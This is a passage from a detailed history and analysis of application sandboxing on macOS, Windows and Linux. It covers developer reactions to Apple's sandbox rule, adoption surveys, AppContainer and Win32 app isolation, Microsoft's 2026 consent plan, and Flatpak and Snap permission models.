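Most of the complaints in 2012 came from developers who had lost features or sales, but Arment was more concerned about their customers. He argued that Apple had narrowed the range of programs it would accept after people had already bought some of the ones it now excluded. During the Mac App Store's first year he had bought as much as he could there, even paying again for programs he already owned to get automatic updates and easy reinstallation. After developers left, he no longer trusted that a program he bought there would still be available a year later, and he expected to buy directly from developers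 whenever he could.

He thought the effects would build on one another. Customers whose programs had left the store would buy elsewhere next time. With fewer buyers, fewer developers could afford to sell only through the store. Developers would also avoid iCloud, because they could not count on staying in the store. Even if Apple wanted to make the store the only source of Mac software, it would be unable to, and the store might end up as an "irrelevant, low-traffic flea market".

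The Mac Observer's *Apple’s Sandboxing Nontroversies* took Apple's side. It argued that the rule was for people like the columnist's father-in-law, a skilled builder who wanted a computer that worked without antivirus subscriptions, and not for people who followed the dispute on Mac blogs. It also pointed out that Smile could still sell Mac software outside the Mac App Store. This defends sandboxing as a condition of sale, but it does not answer Arment's complaint about people who had already paid.

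Arment relied on his own buying habits and a guess that others would react as he did. Panic later published sales figures that bear on that guess. Coda left the store in mid-October 2014, and Panic compared September with November to avoid the new-release surge. It sold a couple of hundred fewer copies in November, but revenue from Coda rose by about 44 per cent. Customers were willing to buy directly, as Arment expected. Revenue rose because Apple no longer took its 30 per cent and because Panic had ended a sale, which returned the price from $79 to $99. A copy sold in the store had brought in about $55 after commission, and a direct sale now brought in $99 before card fees. Panic warned that Coda was an established program with loyal customers, and that a little-known developer would find leaving much harder.

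The store did not empty, as Arment had feared it would. The University of Hamburg study by Blochberger and colleagues counted 8,366 free programs there in 2018, about a quarter of the total, which implies more than 30,000 programs in all. That total does not indicate whether customers went there for serious purchases.

### Why developers could afford to leave

The sandbox rule would have been far more powerful if Apple had closed the Mac to software from outside its store, as it had the iPhone. In February 2012 Apple announced Gatekeeper as part of Mountain Lion, indicating that it would keep the Mac open. Developers who register with Apple can get a *Developer ID*, a certificate for signing programs sold outside the store. Gatekeeper checks the signature when a user first opens a downloaded program. By default, it allows programs from the store and from registered developers, and blocks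 the rest. The signature identifies the developer and shows whether anyone has altered the program since it was signed, but it does not restrict the program, which still runs with the user's full authority.

The developer of Clipstart, a video organiser, wrote in *Sandboxing and Clipstart* (2012) that Gatekeeper gave him "a way out", because he doubted Apple would have built it if it planned to abandon software from outside the Mac App Store. He said he would remove Clipstart from the store with its next release. Atlassian assured users it would sign SourceTree with its Apple certificate, so the app should run on Mountain Lion without any change to the settings.

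Apple later tightened its requirements for software sold outside the Mac App Store but never made the sandbox one of them. Since macOS 10.15 (Catalina, 2019), this software has also had to pass *notarization*, in which the developer uploads a program and Apple scans it for malware. A notarized program has to use the Hardened Runtime, a set of restrictions that block some common attacks, such as loading unsigned code. These measures address malware and tampering but leave a legitimate program's file access largely unchanged. Since Mojave, macOS has also asked the user for permission before any program, sandboxed or not, reads certain private data such as the address book.

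Leaving still cost money and effort. *Sandboxing follow-up* (2012), by the developer of Clipstart, quotes Tsai on how the store drew developers in. Each new requirement looked like only a little more work, until a successful developer was "sort of locked into it" by what customers reasonably expected. Moving those customers was a job in itself:

- Coda 2.5 looked for an installed store copy and unlocked itself at no charge.
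- Sketch asked customers to email the receipt for their purchase and set a deadline of 31 March 2017.
- PopClip recognises a store purchase and, according to PopClip's *Migrate from the Mac App Store (MAS) edition to the Standalone edition*, offers people who bought it in 2018 or earlier a discounted upgrade, which the store never allowed in that form.

By the time Sketch left the Mac App Store, any Mac program could save documents to iCloud Drive, even if it was sold elsewhere, so Sketch did not have to build a replacement for iCloud as Panic had.

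### The returns of Transmit, BBEdit and Sketch

At its developer conference in June 2018, Apple named Transmit among the programs returning to the Mac App Store. Panic's help page, *Where can I purchase Transmit?*, dates its release there to 14 November 2018. BBEdit followed; Tsai's index reports the plan in February 2019 and the return itself on 4 April. The index lists Sketch's return in January 2024.

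Apple had changed the sandbox, though less than developers' returns to the store might suggest. Mojave, released in September 2018, let sandboxed programs change files that belong to another user or to the system, provided the user authorises it and the developer has an entitlement, which Apple grants on request. Panic wrote that the sandbox had "evolved enough" for the store version of Transmit to do nearly everything the direct version could. But the sandbox still ruled out most of what it had before, such as controlling other programs through the accessibility interfaces, so Smile and PopClip gained nothing from the change.

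The terms of sale had changed as well. According to MacStories, the store version of Transmit came with a seven-day free trial, which addressed Panic's complaint about demos. It cost $24.99 a year, while a direct copy cost $45 once, so a store customer who subscribed for two years paid more. BBEdit also came back as a subscription. Subscriptions remove the problem of upgrade pricing because they include new versions. In both cases the file access, the trial and the subscription arrived at nearly the same time, so it is impossible to tell which one the developers had been waiting for.

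Both companies kept selling their apps directly. The store version of Transmit lacks a command that opens a folder in the Terminal, which Panic says it removed at Apple's request, and has some minor sandbox restrictions. BBEdit's return to the store relied on the prompt for wider file access described earlier, and users who agreed to it restored much of the access the sandbox had removed.

### What two surveys found

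Individual departures do not show what most developers did. Blochberger and colleagues tried to measure this. Between November 2017 and September 2018 they scanned the Mac App Store daily and downloaded every free program available in Germany. In September 2018 they also made one pass through MacUpdate, a download site that does not require sandboxing. They counted a program as sandboxed only if its signature included the sandbox entitlement and the operating system confirmed, about 30 seconds after launch, that the sandbox was active.

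In 2024, Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova repeated the Hamburg study in *R+R*, adding programs from GitHub, where developers publish source code, and Homebrew Cask, a tool for installing Mac software. All three work at MacPaw, which sells Mac software and so has an interest in how people see the store's rules, although their method closely follows the original.

| | Hamburg, 2017–2018 | MacPaw, 2023–2024 |
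|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store programs with an active sandbox | 93.5% of 8,366 | 99.1% of 4,314 |
| MacUpdate programs with an active sandbox | 10.9% of 4,672 | 26.1% of 564 |
| GitHub and Homebrew programs with an active sandbox | Not studied | 17.8% of 1,757 |
| Programs in both the store and MacUpdate, sandboxed only in the store | 94 of 173 | 14 of 27 |

The store figures show that Apple enforced its rule. Almost all of the 535 store programs without the sandbox entitlement in the Hamburg study dated from before June 2012, and some had received updates since then. Six more had the entitlement but ran without a sandbox, because an invisible marker at the start of their entitlement files caused the setup software to skip creating one. A dishonest developer could have added the marker on purpose. Apple fixed the error in macOS 10.13.5 after the researchers reported it.

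Programs available in both the Mac App Store and MacUpdate are the best evidence of what developers preferred, because the same developer made the same program for both. The Hamburg study found 173 such programs, 147 of which had a sandboxed store version. Of those 147, 94 (nearly two-thirds) had no sandbox in their MacUpdate version, while 53 kept it there even though it wasn't required. The study concluded that Apple's enforcement was the main reason Mac programs were sandboxed at all. However, it matched programs only by their internal identifiers and could not determine whether the versions without a sandbox had extra features or were out of date. If many were out of date, the figures overstate how many developers chose to leave the sandbox out.

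The rise on MacUpdate from 10.9 to 26.1 per cent is much less certain than it looks. Pastukhova and colleagues read it as a sign that the store's rule was influencing developers elsewhere, but they could determine the sandbox status of only 564 of the 2,239 MacUpdate programs they selected. Programs that fail to run on a current Mac tend to be old, and a program from before 2011 could not have used the App Sandbox. Losing those programs would raise the share even if no developer had changed anything. The two surveys also drew on different sets of programs. Even if the rise is real, about three in four of the MacUpdate programs that the researchers could check still ran with full user authority twelve years after the store's rule began.

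The open-source figure of 17.8 per cent describes software from those two sources more than open-source software as such, because Homebrew Cask also installs closed-source commercial programs such as Google Chrome. The store sample excluded programs that ran only on newer versions of macOS, because programs had to be downloaded through an old one. Both surveys also collected only store programs that were free at the time. The Hamburg team thought this mattered little, citing earlier work that found few differences between free and paid programs. But Coda, BBEdit and TextExpander were all paid, and figures for free store programs provide little evidence of how professional tools like these fared.

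Most developers who sandboxed their programs asked for modest permissions. In the Hamburg study, 65 per cent of sandboxed store programs could make outgoing network connections and 43 per cent could read and write files that the user selects. Only 3.2 per cent had a temporary exception for controlling other programs, the kind SourceTree would have needed, and MacPaw's figure was 3.8 per cent. Blochberger and colleagues manually examined the programs with the most permissions and found nothing suspicious, but they saw only which permissions the programs declared, not which they used. Developers added permissions to later versions more than twice as often as they removed them.

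### Helpers with more rights than the main program

A program may do some of its work in *helpers*, separate processes with their own entitlements, so its sandbox status does not show everything it can do. Krstić's sample downloader is split up like this, and Apple recommends the approach to reduce risk.

A developer can also do the reverse, sandboxing the main program and giving a helper rights that the main program lacks. When the main program needs to do something the sandbox forbids, it sends a request to the helper, which does it. Developers can easily set this up by accident, because Apple's development software turns the sandbox off by default for new helpers.

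Blochberger and colleagues compared each helper's entitlements with those of its main program. In the Mac App Store, 94 of 135 helpers had fewer rights than the main program and only four had more, which suggests that Apple's reviewers checked helpers as well. On MacUpdate, 199 of 283 helpers had more rights, and nearly all of those had no sandbox. They belonged to 95 of the 110 MacUpdate programs that the team found with helpers. A program without a sandbox has full user authority, which no helper could exceed, so these 95 were presumably among the 511 that the survey counted as sandboxed. If so, the developers of almost one in five programs sandboxed by choice had left a way around the sandbox.

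MacPaw's data support the same conclusion, but less firmly. Pastukhova and colleagues found 92 sandboxed programs whose helpers had no entitlements and so, on macOS, no sandbox. Of those programs, 91 came from outside the store. The counts are rough because the categories account for only 202 of the 420 programs the study set out to classify. Both studies also missed any helper that a program asks the user to install later.

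A sandbox on the main program is still useful when its helper runs without one. An attacker who exploits the main program can use the helper only for the operations its developer built into it, and a careful developer can keep these few and check each request. SourceTree, for example, could have used a helper that only opened the Terminal at a chosen folder. But the protection then depends on how well each developer wrote the helper, and Krstić had argued that a sandbox should make this kind of trust in individual programmers unnecessary.

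## Windows from compulsory AppContainer to full-trust apps, 2012–2026

Microsoft introduced a sandbox for desktop applications, the *AppContainer*, in Windows 8, which went on sale on 26 October 2012, less than five months after Apple's deadline. Apple had asked developers to move existing Mac programs into a sandbox, but Microsoft left existing Windows programs alone and created a second kind of application that always ran in an AppContainer. Home users could get these applications only from the new Windows Store. Ordinary programs kept full user authority, so developers did not have to cut features or withdraw products. They could also ignore the new kind of application, and many did. Over the next nine years Microsoft let ordinary programs into its store without a sandbox, and since 2023 it has looked for other ways to limit them.

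### How an AppContainer confines a program

Windows identifies users and groups by numbers called *security identifiers*, or SIDs. Each running program carries a *token*, a record that includes the SIDs of the user who started it and of that user's groups. Each file has a list of the SIDs that may open it, and Windows checks the token against that list. A conventional program's token identifies the user but not the program.

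An AppContainer adds the program's own identity to the token. It works in five steps:

1. The developer ships the application as a signed package with a *manifest*, a file of declarations. Windows derives a SID for the application from the package's name. As Microsoft (2022) explained on a developer blog, it hashes the name and turns the first 28 bytes of the result into seven numbers.
2. The manifest lists the *capabilities* the application needs, which correspond to Apple's entitlements. Each capability has a SID too. According to Microsoft's *What are these SIDs of the form S-1-15-3-xxx?* (2022), the one for outgoing internet connections is S-1-15-3-1.
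3. When the user starts the application, Windows puts the application's SID and its capability SIDs in the token and marks the process as *low integrity*. By default, only processes at medium integrity or above, which include ordinary programs, can write to files and other objects.
4. Windows checks each request against both the user and the application. Microsoft's *Implementing an AppContainer* describes how the company changed the checking function so that any access list written before AppContainers existed refuses them. Microsoft then edited the lists of the resources that applications should be able to reach.
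5. For anything else, the application has to go through a *broker*, a system process with more rights. To open a user's document it shows the system's file picker, which works like the Mac's powerbox.

The fourth step follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. The application cannot access a tax return saved in 2005, even though nobody has changed the file's access list since. Windows also attaches the token when it creates the process, so the application's code never runs outside the sandbox. This avoids the gap that Swami exploited on the Mac.

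The combined identity also prevents an application from using its user's credentials to log in elsewhere. Microsoft's *AppContainer isolation* explains that the application's own credentials belong to that user and that application together. According to Scorpio Software's *Fun with AppContainers*, Windows stores named objects, which programs use to signal one another, under a name that contains the application's SID, so one confined application cannot interfere with another's objects.

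### What a Windows 8 store app gave up

By default, a store app could not read or write most of the system outside its own data folder. BeyondTrust's *Application Sandboxing in Windows 8* lists ten capabilities that a developer could declare. One gave the app access to the user's Music folder, and another let it act as the logged-in user on a company network, which removed the protection of credentials. Microsoft accepted apps with the most sensitive capabilities, including access to the Documents folder, only from developers with a company account.

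The code editor from the Mac example could hardly have existed as a Windows 8 store app. Such an app could open a project through the picker and keep access to it for the next launch, but it could not start a compiler installed on the machine, load plugin code from outside its own package, or connect to a test server running on the same PC. Windows also suspended it seconds after the user switched away, so a long build would have stopped. The app filled the screen or shared it with one other app, and it could not monitor keystrokes in other programs or control their windows.

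The AppContainer caused only some of these limits. Windows suspended apps to save battery on tablets, and full-screen apps were a design choice. But developers got the sandbox, the tablet interface and the compulsory store as one package.

Windows 10, released on 29 July 2015, let Store apps run in ordinary windows but kept them in an AppContainer by default. The apps became part of the *Universal Windows Platform* (UWP), a framework for writing one application that ran on PCs, phones and the Xbox console. In 2018 Microsoft added a capability, much like full disk access on the Mac, that gave an app access to all the files the user could reach. The app still had to use particular programming interfaces, the store reviewed the developer's reasons for requesting the capability, and the user could switch the access off.

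Developers could also package a UWP front end with a conventional program, which the front end could start with the user's authority. Packages in the store needed Microsoft's approval to do this. The Hamburg researchers found the same arrangement among Mac programs on MacUpdate.

### Five causes of weak uptake

The sandbox was one of at least five causes of the store's small selection of apps. Critics at the time often blamed it, but there is better evidence for some of the other causes.

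The missing interfaces kept out the programs described above, such as development tools and utilities that act on other programs. The sandbox also restricted several large games that came to the Windows Store as UWP apps in early 2016. Players could not install modifications or use familiar overlay tools, because these work by changing a game's files or loading code into its process, which an AppContainer prevents. Players also complained that the games tied their frame rate to the monitor's refresh rate. That was a limitation of the framework, and Microsoft removed it in May 2016 without weakening the sandbox.

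The second cause was the work of rewriting programs. A developer had to learn new programming interfaces and rebuild the program's screens, and the result would not run on Windows 7, which had more users than Windows 8 throughout the latter's life. The old program ran on both, so the rewrite only added work.

Demand for the new apps was small even where sandboxing played no part. Windows 8 made an exception for web browsers, letting the user's default browser run in the new full-screen interface with the rights of an ordinary program. Mozilla spent about two years on such a version of Firefox and abandoned it in March 2014. It said it had never seen more than 1,000 people use the test version on any day, while millions were testing desktop Firefox. Volunteer testers are not typical users, but sandboxing cannot explain why so few of them used this version.

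Microsoft's best argument for UWP was that one application would reach every Windows device, and in 2015 it forecast a billion of them within two or three years, including phones. In July 2015, three weeks before Windows 10 came out, Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion, mostly for the phone business it had bought from Nokia. Microsoft executive Joe Belfiore tweeted in October 2017 that the company had paid developers and even written apps for them, but the "volume of users is too low for most companies to invest". Without phones, a UWP app had little more reach than a conventional Windows program.

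The last cause was distrust of Microsoft's control over distribution. It mattered most to companies that sold other people's software, and they opposed the new platform openly.

### Newell's and Sweeney's objections

Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, called Windows 8 "a catastrophe for everyone in the PC space" at a games conference in Seattle in July 2012. Valve's Steam service is the largest store for PC games, and Newell had worked at Microsoft for 13 years before founding the company. He expected some PC makers to leave the market and profit margins to collapse. He said Valve was bringing Steam to Linux as a hedge in case Windows became less open.

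Microsoft designed Windows 8 so that the store rule covered only the new kind of app, and Steam ran on the desktop as it had on Windows 7. But Microsoft also sold Windows RT, a version for tablets with ARM processors, on which users could install only store apps. Newell could therefore point to a Windows that already worked the way he feared, although it sold badly and Microsoft soon dropped it.

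Tim Sweeney, the founder of Epic Games, wrote in the Guardian on 4 March 2016 that UWP was "a closed platform-within-a-platform" and the first apparent step towards locking down the consumer PC. He accepted that Microsoft could run a store but objected that it gave new Windows features only to UWP apps while making those apps hard to get from anywhere else. Installing one from a website (*sideloading*) required a Windows 10 setting that was hard to find and off by default. He asked Microsoft to let anyone install UWP apps from the web as easily as ordinary programs, let other companies run stores for them, and let developers take payment directly.

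Kevin Gallo, a Microsoft vice president, replied in the same newspaper that UWP was "a fully open ecosystem, available to every developer", and that any store could support it. He added that the November 2015 update to Windows 10 had made sideloading available by default. Phil Spencer, who ran Xbox, publicly repeated that the platform was open, and Sweeney welcomed this but asked for technical details. Still suspicious, Sweeney predicted that summer in the games magazine Edge that Microsoft would spend five years updating Windows to make Steam gradually worse, until people gave up on it.

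Neither man objected to sandboxing itself. Microsoft could have met all of Sweeney's conditions and still run every UWP app in an unchanged AppContainer. Microsoft chose to link the sandbox to its store, much as Apple had chosen to reserve iCloud for programs in its store. Each company attached a security measure to a sales channel from which it took a commission, which gave rivals a commercial reason to reject both.

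His prediction about Steam was wrong. In May 2019 Microsoft announced that it would sell more of its own games on Steam, and in September 2021 it announced that the Epic Games Store would be available through the Microsoft Store. It is impossible to tell whether Microsoft never intended a lockdown or gave up on one because developers stayed away.

### The retreat, 2015–2021

In April 2015, before Windows 10 came out, Microsoft announced Project Centennial, later called the Desktop Bridge, which would let developers put conventional programs in store packages without rewriting them. The Windows 10 Anniversary Update added support for it in August 2016, and the first converted programs, including the note-taking program Evernote, appeared in the store that September.

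The manifest of a converted program declares a capability called `runFullTrust`. Windows then starts the program at medium integrity with the user's own token, as if the user had installed it from a website. Microsoft calls this *full trust*, and it lets the program read and change any of the user's documents. Packaging does make the program easier to remove. Windows redirects what the program writes to the user's settings folders and to the registry (Windows' database of settings) into a private copy, so that uninstalling the program removes everything.

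Well-known programs soon came to the store through the Desktop Bridge, including Spotify in 2017 and Apple's iTunes in 2018. The store itself had changed little, which suggests that having to rewrite programs and run them in an AppContainer had been obstacles. The Desktop Bridge removed both requirements at once, so these arrivals don't show which mattered more.

Windows 10 S, which ran only programs from the store, added another reason to use the Desktop Bridge. Microsoft announced it on 2 May 2017 alongside the Surface Laptop. Buyers who needed other programs could switch to Windows 10 Pro, at first for free. In March 2018 Microsoft turned the edition into *S mode*, a setting that PC makers could enable on ordinary editions and users could turn off for free, but not turn back on.

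S mode restricts where programs come from but does not confine them. Office, the most important software on the Surface Laptop, came from the store as a set of full-trust programs. In February 2018 the journalist Brad Sams reported, from internal Microsoft figures, that about 60 per cent of customers with Windows 10 S machines from other manufacturers had stayed on Windows 10 S. Most of those who switched did so within a day of getting the machine. The figures exclude Surface devices, whose buyers paid more and may have wanted more software.

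Microsoft lifted the last restrictions on its store in 2021. Until then, browsers in the store had to use Microsoft's engine, which kept out Chrome and Firefox and partly justified complaints about the company's control. On 24 June, when it presented Windows 11, Microsoft said that the store would accept ordinary installers without packaging. Developers of anything except games could use their own payment system and keep all the revenue. Firefox was in the store by November. UWP lost an advantage, because running in an AppContainer no longer gave an app access to a store that was closed to ordinary programs. Privacy Guides' *Windows is Testing New Privacy Protections For Apps* (2026) describes UWP as no longer in active development, although existing apps still run.

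Nobody appears to have published a count of how many Windows programs run in an AppContainer. Microsoft used to announce how many apps its store held, but those totals don't measure use, and since 2016 they have included both sandboxed and full-trust apps. The Mac surveys could compare a store that enforced the sandbox with a download site that did not, but a similar Windows survey would first have to check whether each store app is sandboxed.

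### Browsers, where the AppContainer succeeded

Programs distributed outside the store can use AppContainers, and browsers have used them heavily. Internet Explorer 10, released with Windows 8, could run its tabs in them. The first version of Microsoft Edge, in 2015, ran entirely inside AppContainers, and Google Chrome later used them for the processes that display web pages.

Chrome had a sandbox on Windows before AppContainers existed. Documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes a token in which almost every security identifier (SID) is "deny only", so Windows may use it to refuse access but never to grant it. A process with this token can open almost nothing by itself and has to request access through a broker, which is part of the browser and runs with the user's rights. AppContainers added network restrictions to this design.

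Browser makers had several advantages over other developers in adopting sandboxing. People never expected a web page to read their documents, so confining the code that displays the page took nothing away from users. File uploads already went through a dialog in which the user picked the file. The same company wrote the confined code and the broker, so it could change both at once when something failed. The benefit was also unusually large because browsers constantly run untrusted code. Companies could also ship the sandbox through their own installers without giving Microsoft a share of revenue.

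Plugins made browsers harder to sandbox. When Microsoft brought AppContainers to the desktop version of Internet Explorer 10, it left them off by default because many toolbars and add-ons could not run inside them. Chrome dropped support for its old-style plugins in 2015, but few code editors could do the same without losing customers.

Since Office 2013, Microsoft Office on Windows 8 or later has also opened documents from the internet in a read-only view that runs in an AppContainer. Users click a button to leave this view and start editing. Most people only want to read such a document at first, and reading requires very little access.

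### Win32 app isolation, the second attempt

In May 2023 Microsoft announced *Win32 app isolation*, a way to run programs built on the traditional Win32 programming interface in an AppContainer without rewriting them. The public preview began on 14 June. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) describes the feature as "designed to be the default isolation standard on Windows clients". Microsoft argued, as Krstić had for the Mac, that confinement limits the damage when an attacker finds an unknown flaw.

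The design tries to remove what had made AppContainers burdensome for developers. According to Microsoft's *Application isolation*, the Application Capability Profiler runs the program in a learning mode that allows every operation but records those the sandbox would have refused. The developer then copies the resulting list of capabilities into the manifest, without the repeated failures that Mac developers had to work through. The profiler records only what the tester does, so a feature that nobody tries can fail later on a customer's machine.

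If the user picks a file in a dialog or drags it into a sandboxed program, a system component called the Brokering File System opens the file and passes it to the program. If the program tries to open something in the user's folders on its own, Windows can ask the user for permission, provided the developer has declared a capability for such prompts. If the program writes to places such as the registry, Windows gives it a private copy to change. Microsoft did not want to prompt users about program files and registry keys, because people can't judge such requests and an attacker could use the prompts to escape the sandbox. Windows asks for permission to use the camera, microphone and location regardless of what the developer declares.

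This arrangement is more forgiving than that of Windows 8, where an app could not request access to an arbitrary folder by trying to open it. Comments in a packaging script on PowerShell Gallery, a script-sharing site, contrast two ways of confining a packaged desktop program. Since a 2020 version of Windows 10, a developer has been able to remove the full-trust capability and put the program in a plain AppContainer, where Windows refuses anything the manifest does not grant. Under Win32 app isolation, which the developer must also opt into, Windows asks the user instead.

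Analysts saw within weeks that this choice was the weak point. Sanfilippo (2023), in *Win32 App Isolation*, noted that developers had to package their programs to use the feature and could decline to. It therefore protected against accidents in legitimate programs but not against malicious ones. He also placed it in a long and confusing list of Windows sandboxes. Thurrott's *Win32 App Isolation Enters Public Preview* raised questions about how the prompts would affect everyday use and whether the feature was connected to Windows 10X, an edition designed to run desktop programs in containers, which Microsoft cancelled in 2021.

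Progress since then has been slow. Microsoft's *App isolation release notes* list improvements such as printing, drag and drop, and fewer file prompts, but the latest entry dates from 21 November 2024. A change from October 2024 lets a single package run isolated on versions of Windows that support the feature and with full trust on those that do not. Developers no longer need to maintain two packages, but customers on older versions of Windows run the program without a sandbox. *Secure corporate data and privacy with Win32 app isolation* (Poulsen, 2025) was still presenting the feature to IT staff in March 2025. Microsoft's *App isolation overview* labels it a preview and requires Windows 11 version 24H2. In August 2026, Privacy Guides described the feature as stuck, with an uncertain future.

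### Microsoft's 2026 plan for consent

On 9 February 2026 Microsoft proposed that, instead of relying on developers to confine their programs, Windows should ask users for consent. Under the plan, set out in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026), Windows would prompt users, "just like on your smartphone", when any program tried to reach files, the camera or the microphone, or to install other software. Users could see and withdraw the permissions they had granted. A companion measure, Windows Baseline Security Mode, would by default let only properly signed programs, services and drivers run, though users or administrators could allow exceptions.

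Microsoft presented the plan as a response to programs that override settings or install extra software without the user's knowledge. It promised that people could still install any program and that "well-behaved" existing programs would keep working. It also promised to make the change in phases but gave no dates.

The first phase reached testers in August. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is getting a major privacy upgrade* (2026) found an experimental build with separate camera, microphone and location switches for each desktop program. Store apps had had such switches for years, but desktop programs had shared a single switch, so a user could not allow Discord to use the microphone and refuse Chrome. On 30 October the new switches reached the Beta channel, a later stage of public testing. Huculak's *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* (2026) reported that users see a prompt the first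 time a program needs one of these resources, and that programs that already had access keep it. Pplware's *Windows 11*, which covered another experimental build, found no official release date.

By late November 2026 the parts of Microsoft's efforts stood like this:

| What Microsoft announced | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Switches and prompts for desktop programs' use of the camera, microphone and location | In test builds, with no release date |
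| Prompts when desktop programs open the user's files | Not among the controls in those builds |
| Only signed programs, services and drivers by default | Not in general release; a related check of the PC's security settings is in preview |
| Win32 app isolation | Preview since June 2023 |

Windows baseline protection is a related check, which Microsoft described on 17 November in *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) as a continuation of the February plan. According to Mynavi News' *Windows 11に新セキュリティ機能、設定によってはアプリが起動できなくなる可能性* (2026), it tests eight existing protections for start-up, memory and drivers, and Microsoft plans to release it generally in 2027. Programs can query the result and refuse to run on a PC that fails, which may help prevent cheating in exams or games, but the check does not restrict what a program can open.

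Ordinary users received smaller changes. The November update to Windows 11 grouped the camera, microphone and location settings more clearly, according to Windows Central's *I found 11 Windows 11 changes coming in November*. BGR's *20 Cool New Upgrades Your Windows 11 PC Is Getting In November* (2026) reported that it also turned on memory integrity, which protects the kernel from tampering, on all eligible PCs. Neither change affects a program's access to documents. Microsoft has announced separate containers for AI agents in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026).

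Microsoft pointed out in 2023 that a program running with the user's full authority can grant itself access to private information without the user's consent. The new prompts and switches will therefore restrain programs that respect them, but malware may be able to get around them unless Microsoft also confines what programs can access. It has not explained whether Win32 app isolation will do this. Microsoft also warned that year against leaving security decisions to users through cryptic prompts. Camera prompts are easy enough to understand, but file prompts will be harder to get right because desktop programs open so many files.

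Companies including Adobe, 1Password, Electronic Arts, OpenAI and Raycast endorsed the February plan. Raycast makes a launcher that works closely with other parts of the system, the kind of tool that Apple's sandbox tends to exclude. Its co-founder said that users deserve to know what apps can do. The developer of such a tool can accept a permission prompt much more easily than the loss of the tool's main function. But Microsoft had chosen these partners for its own announcement, and they endorsed the plan before Microsoft had published which folders the prompts would cover or what a program would receive when the user refused.

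## Linux and the broad permissions of Flatpak and Snap, 2015–2026

On Linux, no company had the power to make confinement compulsory. Linux users get their system from a *distribution*, such as Fedora or Ubuntu, whose volunteers and employees package thousands of programs for it. Programs packaged this way can do anything the user can. Two newer formats, *Flatpak* and *Snap*, let people package a program once for many distributions, and both include a sandbox. The packager decides how much of the machine the program can access. If a program failed in a tight sandbox, the packager could loosen it until the program worked.

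Alexander Larsson, a programmer at Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, started Flatpak under the name xdg-app. In May 2015 he told Fedora's developers that it would offer "configurable degrees of sandboxing" (*Fedora runtimes and sandboxed desktop applications*, 2015). A month later he wrote in *testing rawhide apps using xdg app* (2015) that it was also a good way to run programs with a partial sandbox or none. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, develops Snap and made its Snap Store Ubuntu's default source of applications in April 2020. Snaps come only from that store. Anyone can set up a store for Flatpaks, but most people use Flathub.

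### How the two sandboxes work

Flatpak gives each program a private view of the machine from which most of the user's files are missing. The steps, as Dunlap, Enck and Reaves (2022), in *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux*, and Larsson describe them, are these:

1. Flatpak combines the program's own files with a *runtime*, a set of shared libraries that many programs use.
2. It starts *Bubblewrap*, a small tool that some coding agents later reused. Bubblewrap creates *namespaces*, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of some part of the system.
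3. In the namespace for files, Bubblewrap places only the program, its runtime, its private data and any folders that its permissions name. If the program tries to open a tax return anywhere else, the file does not exist as far as it can tell.
4. Other namespaces hide processes outside the sandbox and, unless the program has network permission, leave it able to connect only to itself.
5. *Seccomp*, a kernel filter that developers have found hard to configure by hand, blocks risky system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. One of them would let a program inspect and control another.
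6. A filter on *D-Bus*, the message service that connects Linux desktop programs with each other and with the system, passes messages only to the services that the permissions name.

None of this needs administrator rights, as Larsson (2015), in *xdg-app*, stressed when he announced the project publicly.

Snap leaves more of the file system visible and checks each request. It relies on AppArmor, a kernel security module that compares the path of a requested file with a list of permitted paths. According to Ubuntu's *Security and sandboxing*, Snap writes a separate AppArmor profile for every command in a package. It also gives the program a private temporary folder, points the home folder variable to private storage as macOS does, and adds a seccomp filter that lists the system calls the command may make. The packager requests further access through named permissions such as `camera`. Some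 take effect on installation, and others only after the user turns them on.

A snap runs in one of three modes. *Strict* mode enforces the sandbox. *Classic* mode turns it off, so the program has all the user's permissions, and the Snap Store must approve each program that uses this mode. Classic mode would suit the code editor from the earlier example, which has to run the user's own compiler. *Devmode*, meant for testing, logs actions the sandbox would have blocked but allows them.

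Snap uses AppArmor, which checks file paths, so it can give a program access to the home folder but not to *hidden files*, whose names begin with a dot. Linux programs keep settings, login keys and start-up commands in these files. Flatpak's home-folder permission includes them because Flatpak makes whole folders visible. However, Snap loses most of its protection on distributions that don't use AppArmor, such as Fedora.

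### Inkscape's permissions, line by line

A packager lists a program's permissions in its *manifest*, the file that describes how to build and run the package. Dunlap and colleagues printed the manifests of Inkscape, a drawing program, as they stood in 2020. The Flatpak version had seven permission lines:

| Line | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `--share=ipc` | Sharing memory with programs outside the sandbox, which the older Linux display system, X11, requires |
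| `--socket=x11` | Showing windows through X11 |
| `--socket=wayland` | Showing windows through Wayland, the replacement for X11 |
| `--filesystem=host` | Reading and writing the user's whole home folder, other drives and much of the rest of the file system |
| `--filesystem=xdg-run/gvfs` | Opening the folder where the GNOME desktop shows files stored on network servers |
| `--talk-name=org.gtk.vfs` | Sending messages to the service that provides those remote files |
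| `--talk-name=org.gtk.vfs.*` | Sending messages to that service's helpers |

The list does not include network access, so an attacker who took over Inkscape with a malicious drawing could not send anything out directly. But the fourth line lets the attacker add a command to `.bashrc`, a hidden file of commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. The added command runs outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions, including network access.

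The Snap version requested eleven permissions. Seven were for showing windows, using the graphics hardware and fitting in with the desktop. The others were `home` for the user's visible files, `removable-media` for external drives, `cups-control` for printers and `dot-config-inkscape` for Inkscape's own hidden settings. This list is longer but much more restrictive, because an attacker who takes over the snap cannot edit `.bashrc`, although they can still read and change every drawing and letter in the home folder.

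Linux users can edit these permissions, whereas Mac users cannot change an entitlement without breaking the program. Flatpak has a command for adding or removing permissions, and a separate program called Flatseal lets users do the same with switches. Snap users can withdraw a permission but cannot grant one that the packager never requested.

### Why portals helped volunteers so little

Flatpak's developers introduced portals so that programs would not need grants like Inkscape's. For files, a portal works much like the Mac's powerbox. Flatpaks can use portals without any special permission, and Snap adopted them in 2018.

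But the program's own code, or the toolkit it uses to draw its windows, has to call the portal. On Flathub and in the Snap Store, the packager is often a volunteer who can write the manifest but cannot change the program, especially with commercial software such as Zoom, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Slack uses Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology. When Dunlap's team wrote, people had been discussing a suitable file dialog on Electron's issue tracker for five years.

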